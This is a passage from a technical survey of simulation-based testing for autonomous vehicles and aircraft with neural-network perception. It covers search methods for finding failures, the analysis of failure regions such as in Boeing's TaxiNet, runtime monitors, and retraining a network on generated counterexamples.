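where μⱼ is the share of runs in the bucket that were counterexamples and Tⱼ is the number of runs there. It draws the next value from the bucket with the highest Q. Suppose that after 100 runs one bucket has had 40 runs, 20% of them counterexamples, and another has had 5 runs and no counterexample. The first scores 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 and the second 0 + 1.36, so the sampler goes to the neglected bucket.

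When there are several requirements, the sampler records which ones each run violated. It keeps counts only for the worst combinations so far, as ranked by a rulebook, so the search moves from runs that violate a few requirements to runs that violate more. Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a junction where the car had to stay at least 5 m from each of five other vehicles. With a priority order, the search violated four of the five requirements, or all five when it ran simulations in parallel. Without a priority order, it violated three, or four in parallel. When they merged the requirements into a single one that counted as violated only if all five were, cross-entropy sampling found no violations.

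### Learning a sequence of disturbances

So far the sampler has set a few values before the run begins, but many failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a gust of wind followed by a late turn by another aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for such sequences. A program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step it chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the system under test responds.

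The goal also changes. Ordinary falsification looks for the lowest robustness value, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is its probability density in the current state sₜ. The usual reward sums the logarithms of these densities. If the run ends without a failure, the reward also subtracts the miss distance so that near misses guide the search, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes. This penalty needs enough weight, or an ordinary near miss would score higher than an unlikely failure.

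Suppose the braking car's camera takes ten frames per second, and each frame independently has a 10% chance of missing the stopped car. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 m for each missed frame. In clear air it has 4.7 m to spare, so three misses in a row cause a violation, with a probability of about 0.001. Fog has a probability of 0.05 and causes a violation even with no missed frames. Because fog is more likely than three misses in a row, adaptive stress testing would report fog alone. A search for the lowest score would report fog plus 15 missed frames in a row, a full-speed crash with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶. An engineer learns more from the fog-only result, provided the probabilities assumed for fog and missed frames are realistic.

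Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of partial sequences, extends the promising branches more often, and finishes each new branch with random disturbances to estimate its value. It only has to control the seeds of the random number generator, since the same seeds reproduce the same run, so it can work without seeing or setting the simulator's internal state.

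They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near mid-air collisions it found to the development team. A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for likely failures that occur in only one of them. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS. It would work equally well for finding what has got worse after a software update.

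Some methods use different algorithms for different parts of the search. *Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose how other vehicles move during the run, then a genetic algorithm to choose the starting lanes, positions and speeds.

### Testing the network only where it matters

Every method above runs the whole system each time, images included. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid much of that cost. They first replace the network with two imaginary detectors, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither needs images, so these simulations are cheap. The situations then fall into three groups:

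- If the system fails even with the perfect detector, the fault lies elsewhere, for example in the controller or the brakes.
- If it passes even with the always-wrong detector, the network's answer makes no difference.
- If it passes with the perfect detector and fails with the wrong one, the network decides the outcome. This group is the *region of uncertainty*.

If the braking car also has a backup radar that detects obstacles at 25 m in any weather, the earlier figures stay the same because the camera always responds first. When the camera is always wrong, the car relies on the radar and passes at speeds up to 13.9 m/s. It passes at every speed with a perfect camera that responds at 50 m even in fog. The region of uncertainty therefore runs from 13.9 to 20 m/s, and the tester can skip images for the slowest 39% of the speed range.

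The next step tests the real network alone on images from the region of uncertainty. The situations it gets wrong go back into the full simulation, because a wrong answer on one image does not always cause a crash.

The 2017 experiments simulated an emergency braking system that used radar up to 30 m and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia varied the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness, and ran AlexNet, a well-known classifier at the time, on 1,000 such pictures. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. With a dark picture of such a car, a starting speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 m, the full simulation gave a robustness value of −24.6. Other candidates were harmless. At 28 mph and 50 m, for instance, the car stopped with 9.9 m to spare. In one failing case, moving the obstacle sideways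 so that AlexNet recognised it changed the value from −23.9 to 9.1, which is good evidence that the missed detection caused the crash.

A second network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error on a car 4.9 m away. The system doesn't use the camera at that distance, so the error had no effect, though it would lower an accuracy score as much as any other error.

In another simulator, the same researchers trained a small network to detect cows on the road. It reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, but sampling the cow's position, rotation and colour revealed a cluster of errors. Most of the misclassified images they then simulated led to a collision.

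The three-way split assumes that an always-wrong detector is the worst case, which may not hold. A detector that detects the obstacle, loses it and detects it again might make a controller brake and release repeatedly, and the car could crash in a situation where the always-wrong detector was harmless. The method would have discarded that situation before testing the network. The method also depends on a correct link between the simulated situation and the picture, and in the braking experiment the user wrote this link by hand.

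### VerifAI's first experiments

The 2019 version of VerifAI could use its table of counterexamples to steer the sampler. It communicated with simulators over a network connection, so users could attach their own.

In the traffic cone experiment, a disabled car and some cones blocked the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the tested car was supposed to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 m. The search varied the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones in front of an orange car, so the lane change began too late and the tested car hit the disabled one. Dreossi and colleagues report that active samplers found such scenes efficiently, but don't compare these samplers with random sampling.

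In the second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues reconstructed a March 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car was going straight through a junction when a human driver turned left into it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers wrote the situation as a Scenic program and drew random starting positions. They then added a simulated warning from the junction to find out how early it had to arrive for the self-driving car to brake in time. They did not need to search for the worst case, because they wanted to know how the outcome varied around a known accident.

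The third experiment tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length, and the network failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. This 3.8% estimates the failure rate over the ranges tested only if the sampling was random, which is unclear. The paper describes the sampling as guided by a reward function in its main text but as random in the caption to the results.

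### Comparisons between samplers

Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, with 30 minutes for each. Cross-entropy found slightly more counterexamples than the bandit, but the bandit's runs were more varied. Both found more counterexamples than the Halton sequence. Running five simulations in parallel multiplied the number of runs by 2.7 to 5, which may well matter more than the choice of sampler.

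For a wider comparison, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results from the yearly ARCH competition for eight tools and for uniform random sampling. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and, in most cases, up to 1,500 runs per trial. The table shows the number of successful trials for some of the tools, with the average number of runs in those trials in brackets. The first three requirements concern a car's automatic transmission, where the search sets the throttle and brake over time. The fourth concerns a neural network that controls the position of a magnet.

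| Requirement | Uniform random | Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | Tree search over the formula (ForeSee) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift to fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (37) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
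| If engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| The magnet settles near its target position | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | 10 (76) | 10 (127) | – | 10 (158) |

Surprisingly, random sampling succeeded in every trial on three of the four requirements, and on the third requirement it beat Bayesian optimisation. It never succeeded on the first, presumably because the car exceeds 120 only if the throttle stays high and the brake low for most of the 20 seconds. If four successive throttle settings all have to lie in the top tenth of their range, random sampling will produce them on average once in 10,000 runs, even ignoring the brake.

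GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, violated this requirement on its first run in every trial. Its prompt contains the requirement and the original signal names, so GPT-5 could infer that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. The benchmark is also more than ten years old, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. GLLMPro needed more runs than random sampling where common sense helps less, such as on the gear-shift requirement.

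The columns aren't strictly comparable. ConBO-LS shared its 1,500 runs among all the requirements of a model, and CRLFal had only 100 runs per trial, which makes its results more impressive. ATheNA's users gave it hand-written hints based on a study of each model. In the first row, the hint was to keep the throttle high, and ATheNA still failed. The competition's independent check did not confirm ATheNA's results for the magnet. The averages leave out failed trials, which favors tools that often fail. Khandait and colleagues name no winner. None of the tools with reported results found a run that violated the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by another neural network.

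These benchmarks are also much simpler than a car with a camera, because their inputs are a few signals and no network has to interpret an image. The results support running a random baseline first and then trying more than one kind of search, but they don't show which sampler would find the orange car soonest.

### How a search fails

A search gets no guidance when many situations have the same score. Cross-entropy failed on the merged objective because a run that broke four requirements scored no better than one that broke none. The usual remedy is a better score, such as one that counts the broken requirements. CRLFal scores parts of a run by how much they contribute to the violation. Sudden jumps in the score also make searching harder. If a detector responds at 45 m in one picture but not at all in a slightly darker one, the margin jumps, and a smooth statistical model will predict badly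 around the jump. *Stochastic Local Search* notes that most falsification techniques are often ineffective on discontinuous scores. Part-X, another entrant in the ARCH competition, divides the space into regions and fits a separate model in each, so the score needs to be smooth only within each region.

Testing every combination of five values per feature takes 25 runs for two features and almost ten million for ten. A faster approximation of the simulator, trained on earlier runs, can screen candidates first. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) combines one with Bayesian optimisation and corrects it during testing, but reports that a poor starting approximation can slow the process in highly complex systems. It is often easier to hold constant the features that seem harmless, but a tester who had done this with the colour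 of the parked car would have missed the failure with the cones.

Discrete choices are difficult for search methods that need numerical inputs. *Dynasto* represents every attribute, including discrete ones such as the lane, by a number on a continuous scale. This works for lanes, since lane 2 lies between lanes 1 and 3, but the numbering of vehicle types would be arbitrary, so finding failures with type 3 would be no reason to expect more with type 4. Other situations can't be described by a fixed list of numbers. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) had to adapt Bayesian optimisation to search over collections of obstacles. Bandits and tree search handle discrete choices more easily.

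In a noisy simulator, the same features can give a different score each time. At 15 m/s in fog, the braking car has a margin of 1.75 m. If timing differences in the simulator shift this margin with a standard deviation of 1 m, about one run in 25 fails. A search that keeps returning to low scores will eventually record such a failure and report 15 m/s as unsafe. The tester should rerun each counterexample several times and report how often it fails. But rerunning can't expose an error that one simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead uses more than one simulator to score each candidate during the search.

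A successful search can also keep finding the same failure. After two rounds of cross-entropy, the braking search might report 100 crashes, all in fog at high speed, which would tell the engineer no more than the first few did. Adaptive random testing counters this by choosing new tests far from earlier ones, on the assumption that failures lie close together. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) keeps this spread, also uses the locations of known failures, and examines whether testing only the most difficult tasks is enough. It wouldn't be enough in the braking example if the car also had a fault at 11 m/s in clear air, because a search that had narrowed to fog would never reach it. The tester can exclude the known failures by adding a constraint to the scenario program, in this case requiring clear air, and use the remaining simulation runs for a new search.

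## From single failures to failure regions and their causes

Suppose a search finds one crash, at 17 m/s in fog, behind a white car on a slight bend. Any of these features could be responsible, alone or in combination, and engineers cannot tell which from one run. They therefore try to find the *failure region*, the set of feature values for which the system always or often violates the requirement. For the braking car, this is "fog and a speed above 15.6 m/s".

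An engineer can read that rule and compare it with what is known about the camera. The region has a probability of 2.2% under the environment model, whereas a crash at exactly 17 m/s has a probability of zero because speed is continuous. A car may also be able to detect the rule's conditions on the road and slow down before it meets them.

### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

The analysis starts from a table with one row per run, one column per semantic feature, and a column for the robustness value. In the 2019 toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues, this *error table* held only counterexamples. For unordered features such as colour, the toolkit found the most frequent values. For ordered features, it used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Both methods suggest candidate causes, but a table of failures alone cannot show whether a value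 is more common in failures than in other runs.

Adding car colour to the invented example shows the difference. Suppose 40% of stopped cars are white, regardless of speed or weather. In 2,000 random runs, about 44 fail.

| Feature value | Share of failing runs | Share of all runs | Failure rate with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White stopped car | 18 of 44 (41%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 2.3% |
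| Speed above 15 m/s | 44 of 44 (100%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 4.4% |
| Fog | 44 of 44 (100%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 44% |

White may well be the most frequent colour among the crashes, but white cars make up the same share of all runs, so the colour explains nothing. Chance alone would usually put between 11 and 24 white cars among 44 failures, so even 24 would be weak evidence. (Colour can matter, as the orange car behind the traffic cones showed, but there the failures depended on it.)

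A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can find the combination of fog and speed. The learning program picks each question to separate failing from passing runs as well as it can. Here the first question is about fog, because every run in clear air passes, and the second is about speed. A rule learner would express the same result as "if fog and speed above 15.6 m/s, then fail".

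When the system has several unrelated faults, it helps to group the failures first. A clustering program puts rows with similar values together, so a second fault at 11 m/s in clear air would form its own group. But failures that start from similar values can unfold differently, so *Dynasto* groups failures by what happened during the run. It uses temporal logic rules to detect events such as cut-ins and braking, then clusters the sequences of events.

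With fewer runs, the edge of the region is uncertain. A table of 200 runs has only about ten in fog. If the fastest passing run in fog is at 14.8 m/s and the slowest failing one is at 16.3 m/s, the threshold could be anywhere in between. The tester can halve this gap with each new run by testing its midpoint. If 15.55 m/s passes and 15.93, 15.74 and 15.64 m/s fail, these four runs narrow the threshold to a range of less than 0.1 m/s. With many features, the edge is a surface, and the tester has to sample around it.

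### Changing one feature at a time

A rule describes where the failures occur, not necessarily what causes them. If the environment model made fog more likely at night, a decision tree might split on fog even though darkness caused the failures. To check, the tester repeats a failing run with one feature changed and everything else the same, including the random seeds.

| Change to the run at 17 m/s in fog | Margin |
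|---|---|
| None | −4.6 m |
| Red stopped car instead of white | −4.6 m |
| Clear air instead of fog | +15.4 m |
| 14 m/s instead of 17 m/s | +4.7 m |

Fog and speed both matter in this run, and colour does not. But changing one factor at a time can mislead when either of two causes is enough to produce the failure. Suppose low sun also cuts the detection distance to 30 m, and a run has both fog and low sun. Removing either one leaves the margin at −4.6 m, so both look harmless. The tester has to remove them together to see the effect.

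*Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to vary a failing scenario while keeping the cause of the failure. It sorts each variant into one of four groups: the scenario is invalid, nothing fails, something else fails, or the same cause produces a failure. A variant belongs to the last group only if its violation is compatible with the original one and the record of the run is consistent with the same cause. Counting crashes alone would be a mistake, because a variant of the fog crash could end in a collision when the car skids on ice in clear air, and adding that variant to the fog region would make the rule wrong.

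### Failure models and spurious failures

Some failure regions reflect a fault in the test. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) calls a failure *spurious* when its input falls outside the conditions the system was designed for. The paper's example is an autopilot that must reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. If the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds, the aircraft cannot climb, and the failure reveals no fault in the autopilot.

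The study aimed to learn *failure models*, sets of readable rules that predict which inputs fail. It covered 16 requirements, 15 for control models from a Lockheed Martin benchmark and one for software that allocates network bandwidth. None of these systems was a neural network, so the study tests the method but not its use on learned components.

Jodat and colleagues used half of each time budget for an initial set of tests, adding tests where failures or passes were scarce. For the other half, one approach fitted a regression tree or a logistic regression to the results and placed new tests near the predicted edge between passing and failing. Another used a *surrogate*, a fast approximation that predicts a test's score. If the surrogate predicts a score of 8 with an error of 2, the true score is probably between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the system. If it predicts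 −1 with the same error, the range from −3 to 1 includes zero, so the method runs the test. The best version trained seven types of surrogate and always used the one with the lowest current error. A rule learner then turned each set of results into a failure model.

| How the second half of the budget was used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, best of seven | 72% | 88% |
| Tests near the edge, regression tree | 64% | 85% |
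| Tests near the edge, logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Adaptive random tests | 57% | 83% |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that really fail, and recall is the share of real failures that the rules predict. The surrogate method's overall accuracy was 83%, and it beat the methods that deliberately sample near the edge. However, it also runs the system mainly where the predicted score is close to zero, and it gets many more labelled tests in the same time, so its better result is not evidence against sampling near the edge.

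At a precision of 72%, more than a quarter of the predicted failures pass, so Jodat and colleagues looked for spurious failures only among rules whose matching tests had all failed. They found 56 such rules for the autopilot and used the aircraft's handbook to confirm that 47 described spurious failures. The other nine could describe spurious failures or point to real faults, so a tester who excluded all 56 regions from further testing might have missed those faults.

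For the bandwidth software, an industry expert approved all seven rules. One of them surprised him by predicting poor quality whenever three traffic classes together used more than 75% of their combined maximum. He looked at the source code and found that these classes had priority over the others.

When a region is spurious, the usual fix is to add a constraint to the environment model. But the real system may still receive such inputs, through a pilot's mistake or a broken sensor. Jodat and colleagues point out that the system then needs safeguards against them.

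Later results from driving are less clear-cut. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes encounters between Apollo, an open-source driving system, and other vehicles by three readable features: the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. Classifiers trained on these features found 64 to 86% of the failure-prone encounters in all scenarios but one, where they found 31%. Their precision was only 12 to 41%, so most of the encounters they flagged led to no failure. Comparing this directly with the 72% would be unfair, because precision tends to be lower when failures are rarer. Some failures began with vehicles 84 m apart, and others with more than 30 seconds to collision, so no simple threshold on closeness would separate failure-prone encounters from the rest.

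*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that all eight autopilots it covers failed in borderline cases, where the right decision changes from waiting to going ahead. Sampling near a boundary is a good way to find these failures. But some failures appeared in cases that were not among the most critical, and a tester who only refined a known boundary could miss them.

### How large is the region?

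An active sampler makes failure regions look larger than they are. Importance sampling, which brought the failure rate in the braking search back to 2.2%, also recovers the true size of a region. The tester gives each run a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the probability of its features under the environment model and q is the probability with which the sampler drew them. The estimated probability of failure in the region is the sum of the weights of its failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. Since q changes during the search, the table needs a column for it.

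The sampler can also distort the comparison of features. Suppose 10% of stopped cars are red, but several of the first few crashes happen to involve red cars, so the sampler then uses red in 30% of its runs. About 30% of later crashes will involve a red car, three times the share in the environment model. The difference disappears when the tester compares the crashes with the sampler's runs, 30% of which also have a red car.

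Some samplers, such as Bayesian optimisation, usually have no simple q, so the tester can use the rule itself instead. Drawing 10,000 scenes from the scenario program and counting those with fog and a speed above 15.6 m/s gives the region's probability to within about 0.3 percentage points, without simulating the car. The tester then runs a few dozen simulations inside the region to estimate how often the car fails there. Multiplying the two figures gives the region's contribution to the failure rate, which excludes any failures elsewhere.

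### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies all of these steps to one industrial system. Boeing had built TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway, for a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where the gaps in the training data were.

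The researchers tested the system in X-Plane, a flight simulator. Their Scenic program drew the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the scenes had no rain and any of six cloud types. The rest had 25 to 100% rain, with only those cloud types that can produce it. The plane started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway, turned by up to 30 degrees. They chose these ranges so that the plane could always reach the centreline in time, which rules out one kind of spurious failure.

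Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because many runs started farther away, the researchers gave the plane 10 seconds to get there:

F[0,10] G(offset ≤ 1.5)

The plane must come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs. The plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

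The toolkit's table recorded every run, including the passing ones. There were only six features, so Fremont, Chiu and colleagues could plot the robustness value against them without a clustering program. TaxiNet consistently did badly in the early morning and well in the late morning. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

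The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the plane did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better. Averaging over the whole day could have hidden both effects. Bright light was not the cause, because TaxiNet worked very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

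The researchers tested this explanation by fixing the plane's position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon, but the fluctuations disappeared when they repeated the experiment with X-Plane's shadows switched off. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows had changed. They relied on the plots, the images and the map to identify the dim morning light and the hidden markings as causes.

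They also had to find out whether the network or the controller caused the failures. They reran the counterexamples with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the plane met the requirement every time. The network's errors had therefore caused all of these failures.

### Retraining TaxiNet

For the first repair, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues drew new scenes from the same Scenic program, took one image from each, and trained a new network on as many images as Boeing had used, with the same training settings. They then tried a version with evenly spread Halton samples, and a specialised version that concentrated on the difficult parts of the runway. In the latter, they raised the share of training scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 m from 20% to 35%.

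| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised scenes | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The Halton version met the requirement only slightly more often than the random one, and with around 4,000 runs per version, chance could explain a difference of one percentage point. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway is too large to be due to chance.

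The specialised network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. One likely reason is that the training set had stayed the same size, so the stretch from 400 to 1,200 m now supplied 10% of the scenes instead of 40%. Overall, 14% of runs still failed, which the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They ran the cycle of testing and retraining only once, and TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

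In one experiment, adding images of known failures to the training data did not improve the network. An appendix to the full version of *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how the researchers took the network trained on random scenes and continued its training with 20% more images. The share of runs that met the requirement rose from 82% to 85% with more random scenes, stayed at 82% with scenes from the failure regions that a cross-entropy sampler had found, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. The added failure images may have skewed the network away from ordinary conditions, but the experiment does not establish this.

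After about 1,200 runs, the cross-entropy sampler put roughly 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, where the plane did worst. That stretch is only 10% of the runway in the original program, so a failure there needs a weight of about 0.13. The sampler gave about 1% of its probability to a set of distances that makes up 70% of the runway, and a failure there needs a weight of about 70. Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimated failure rate still depends heavily on a few runs. In 1,000 runs from this distribution, only about ten would start in that 70%, and one more failure among them would raise the estimate by 7 percentage points.

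### Watching for a failure region in operation

Seshia and colleagues concluded from this case that retraining cannot eliminate every counterexample, and turned to *operating monitors*. An operating monitor runs on the vehicle and warns that the system is about to fail, so that a safer controller or a person can take over. It has to predict failures using only what the vehicle can measure, whereas the monitors in earlier sections read the simulator's exact record of a run.

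In their 2021 tutorial, Seshia and colleagues learned a monitor for TaxiNet from 500 simulations, with the permitted distance relaxed to 2.5 m. They labelled each moment by skipping the next five time steps and checking whether the requirement held in at least eight of the following ten. They then trained a decision tree to predict this label. They excluded the camera images and the network's output from the tree's inputs, because a monitor that relies on the component it is checking may fail along with it.

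The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alerts mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the plane's shadow is visible. But in many runs the plane still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree could not learn this cause because none of its features described the skid marks. Seshia and colleagues added the marks and a history of ten steps. The new monitor handed control to the safe controller after ten steps on the marks and returned it to TaxiNet once the plane had passed them. They support the improvement with example runs but do not report failure rates before and after the change.

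Such a monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose the braking car slows to 15 m/s whenever a sensor reports fog. If the sensor misses fog one time in ten, the failure rate falls from 2.2% to 0.22%. If it also reports fog in 5% of clear runs, the car slows needlessly in almost 5% of all runs. Seshia and colleagues trained their tree to avoid missing dangers, even if that meant more false alarms, but they warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many.

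A monitor can also choose between several learned controllers. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate each controller's probability of violating the requirement in the current conditions, such as weather and time of day. Their monitor picks the controller with the lowest estimate, or switches to a fail-safe if none appears safe enough. It learns from simulated runs with a bandit method. They report that it improved safety and performance in two driving scenarios compared with methods that ignore the conditions.

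They also prove a bound on how much riskier the monitor's choice can be than the best available one. The proof assumes that the probability of a violation follows a logistic model, σ(θ·ξ), where ξ lists the conditions, θ contains one learned weight for each, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. This assumption would not hold for TaxiNet if ξ listed only cloud cover and time of day. Cloud cover would have a single weight, so more cloud would either raise the predicted risk at every hour or lower it at every hour, but the real effect reversed between morning and afternoon. Adding the product of cloud cover and time to ξ would allow for the reversal, but an engineer would first have to notice the reversal in the table of runs.

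## Generating training data from the same models

Once engineers know a failure region, they can generate as many labelled images from it as they like. A test set can consist entirely of failures, because it only has to expose faults. But images of failures alone make a poor training set, as the attempt to repair TaxiNet with pictures of the runway crossing suggested. A network learns any pattern in its training images, including unintended ones.

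The braking program puts a stopped car in every scene, which suits a test. A detector trained on those scenes could report a car in every picture and never be wrong. If the engineers used only the failing scenes, the detector could learn that fog means a car ahead, and the car using it would brake for every patch of fog. A training program therefore needs empty roads too, in fog and in clear air, and enough ordinary driving scenes that the detector doesn't get worse on them. It also needs variety, since the detector may learn little about other cars from a thousand pictures of one white car.

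Correct labels are the easiest part, because the simulator places the car and can compute where it appears in the picture. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026), which concerns sensors that detect single photons, makes the general point that one scene state can determine both the observation and its label. However, if fog hides a car completely, the simulator labels a patch of plain grey as "car", and the detector may learn to detect cars in empty fog. The label generator should leave out anything the camera could not see.

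### Adding counterexamples to the training set

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, proposed a loop:

1. Search for situations that the current network gets wrong.
2. Select some of these counterexamples.
3. Add their labelled images to the original training set.
4. Retrain the network.
5. Test it on fresh samples, and start again with the new network.

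The second step matters because a search often returns many versions of one failure. Counterexamples can be picked at random, or picked so that any two are at least a minimum distance apart. The 2018 paper measured this distance by counting differences in background and car model and adding the numerical distance between the other features. The 2019 toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues could also pick the most similar counterexamples, or generate new ones along the directions in which the known ones vary most. Its documentation recommends passive samplers for a diverse set and active samplers for producing similar counterexamples quickly.

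The 2018 experiments used SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. An image generator pasted one to three cars onto photographs of roads and varied the cars' positions, the brightness, the contrast and a few other features. After training on 1,500 random images, SqueezeDet reached 98% precision and 98% recall on 750 others. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. The search still found many images on which precision or recall fell below 75%.

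For each of four sampling methods, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 such images, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. They also tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images, and a smaller set of 250 images from a search that the table of earlier errors had guided. These are the results on a mixture of the counterexamples that they had kept for testing, averaged over five experiments:

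| Images added to the original 1,500 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, random with a minimum distance | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Counterexamples, guided by the error table (250 images) | 76.6% | 88.1% |

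Comparing against the first row overstates the gains, because every image in this test set is one that the original network got wrong. A second network trained on the same data from a different random start would make somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably score higher without any new data. Comparing against the row for ordinary augmentation corrects for some of this effect. By that comparison, counterexamples from the four samplers added 7 to 10 points of precision, rather than the 13 to 16 measured against the first row.

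Cross-entropy did not improve recall over ordinary augmentation, probably because its counterexamples resemble one another. The last row is the most useful for anyone with a limited budget, since a third as many images did about as well as random sampling. The guided search also found counterexamples faster, with 329 in 10,000 attempts compared with 103 for random sampling.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran the loop three times with random sampling. Collecting the counterexamples took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and they abandoned a fourth round after more than 50 hours. They treat this growing effort as an informal measure of assurance. That seems fair only for failures that random sampling can find, since it would also take a long time to find a small region where failure is certain.

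Precision and recall on the original test set rose slightly over the rounds, to as much as 99.7%, so learning the difficult images did not make the network worse on ordinary ones. Adding more counterexamples did not always help. In the third round, adding counterexamples equal to 17% of the training set gave 88% precision on the newest counterexamples, while adding 50% gave 79%. The better of these networks also scored slightly lower on the first round's counterexamples than the best second-round network, which is a reason to keep testing on old counterexamples.

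### Scenic's car detector

Fremont and colleagues ran a stricter version of the experiment with SqueezeDet and images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They replaced training images instead of adding to them, so a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

Fremont and colleagues first targeted a case that the network handled poorly, in which one car partly hides another. The original 5,000 images came from an existing dataset, collected by driving around at random in the game. They replaced 250 of these images, or 5%, with images from a short Scenic program that places one car behind another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. On the original kind of image, results barely changed, with precision going from 72.9% to 73.1% and recall from 37.1% to 37.0%. The precision gain on overlapping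 cars is probably real, but the recall gain is about as large as chance would produce, given how much the eight runs varied.

The second experiment began with a single mistake. A network that had trained on 4,000 images from general Scenic programs saw three cars in a picture of one. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that held most of that scene fixed and varied the rest. Precision on the original picture was 33%. Changing the car's model and colour brought it to 80%, while changing only the background brought it to 51%, so the background mattered least. Further variations pointed to cars close to the camera and to the angle of view. They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested on 400 general images:

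| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera, at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

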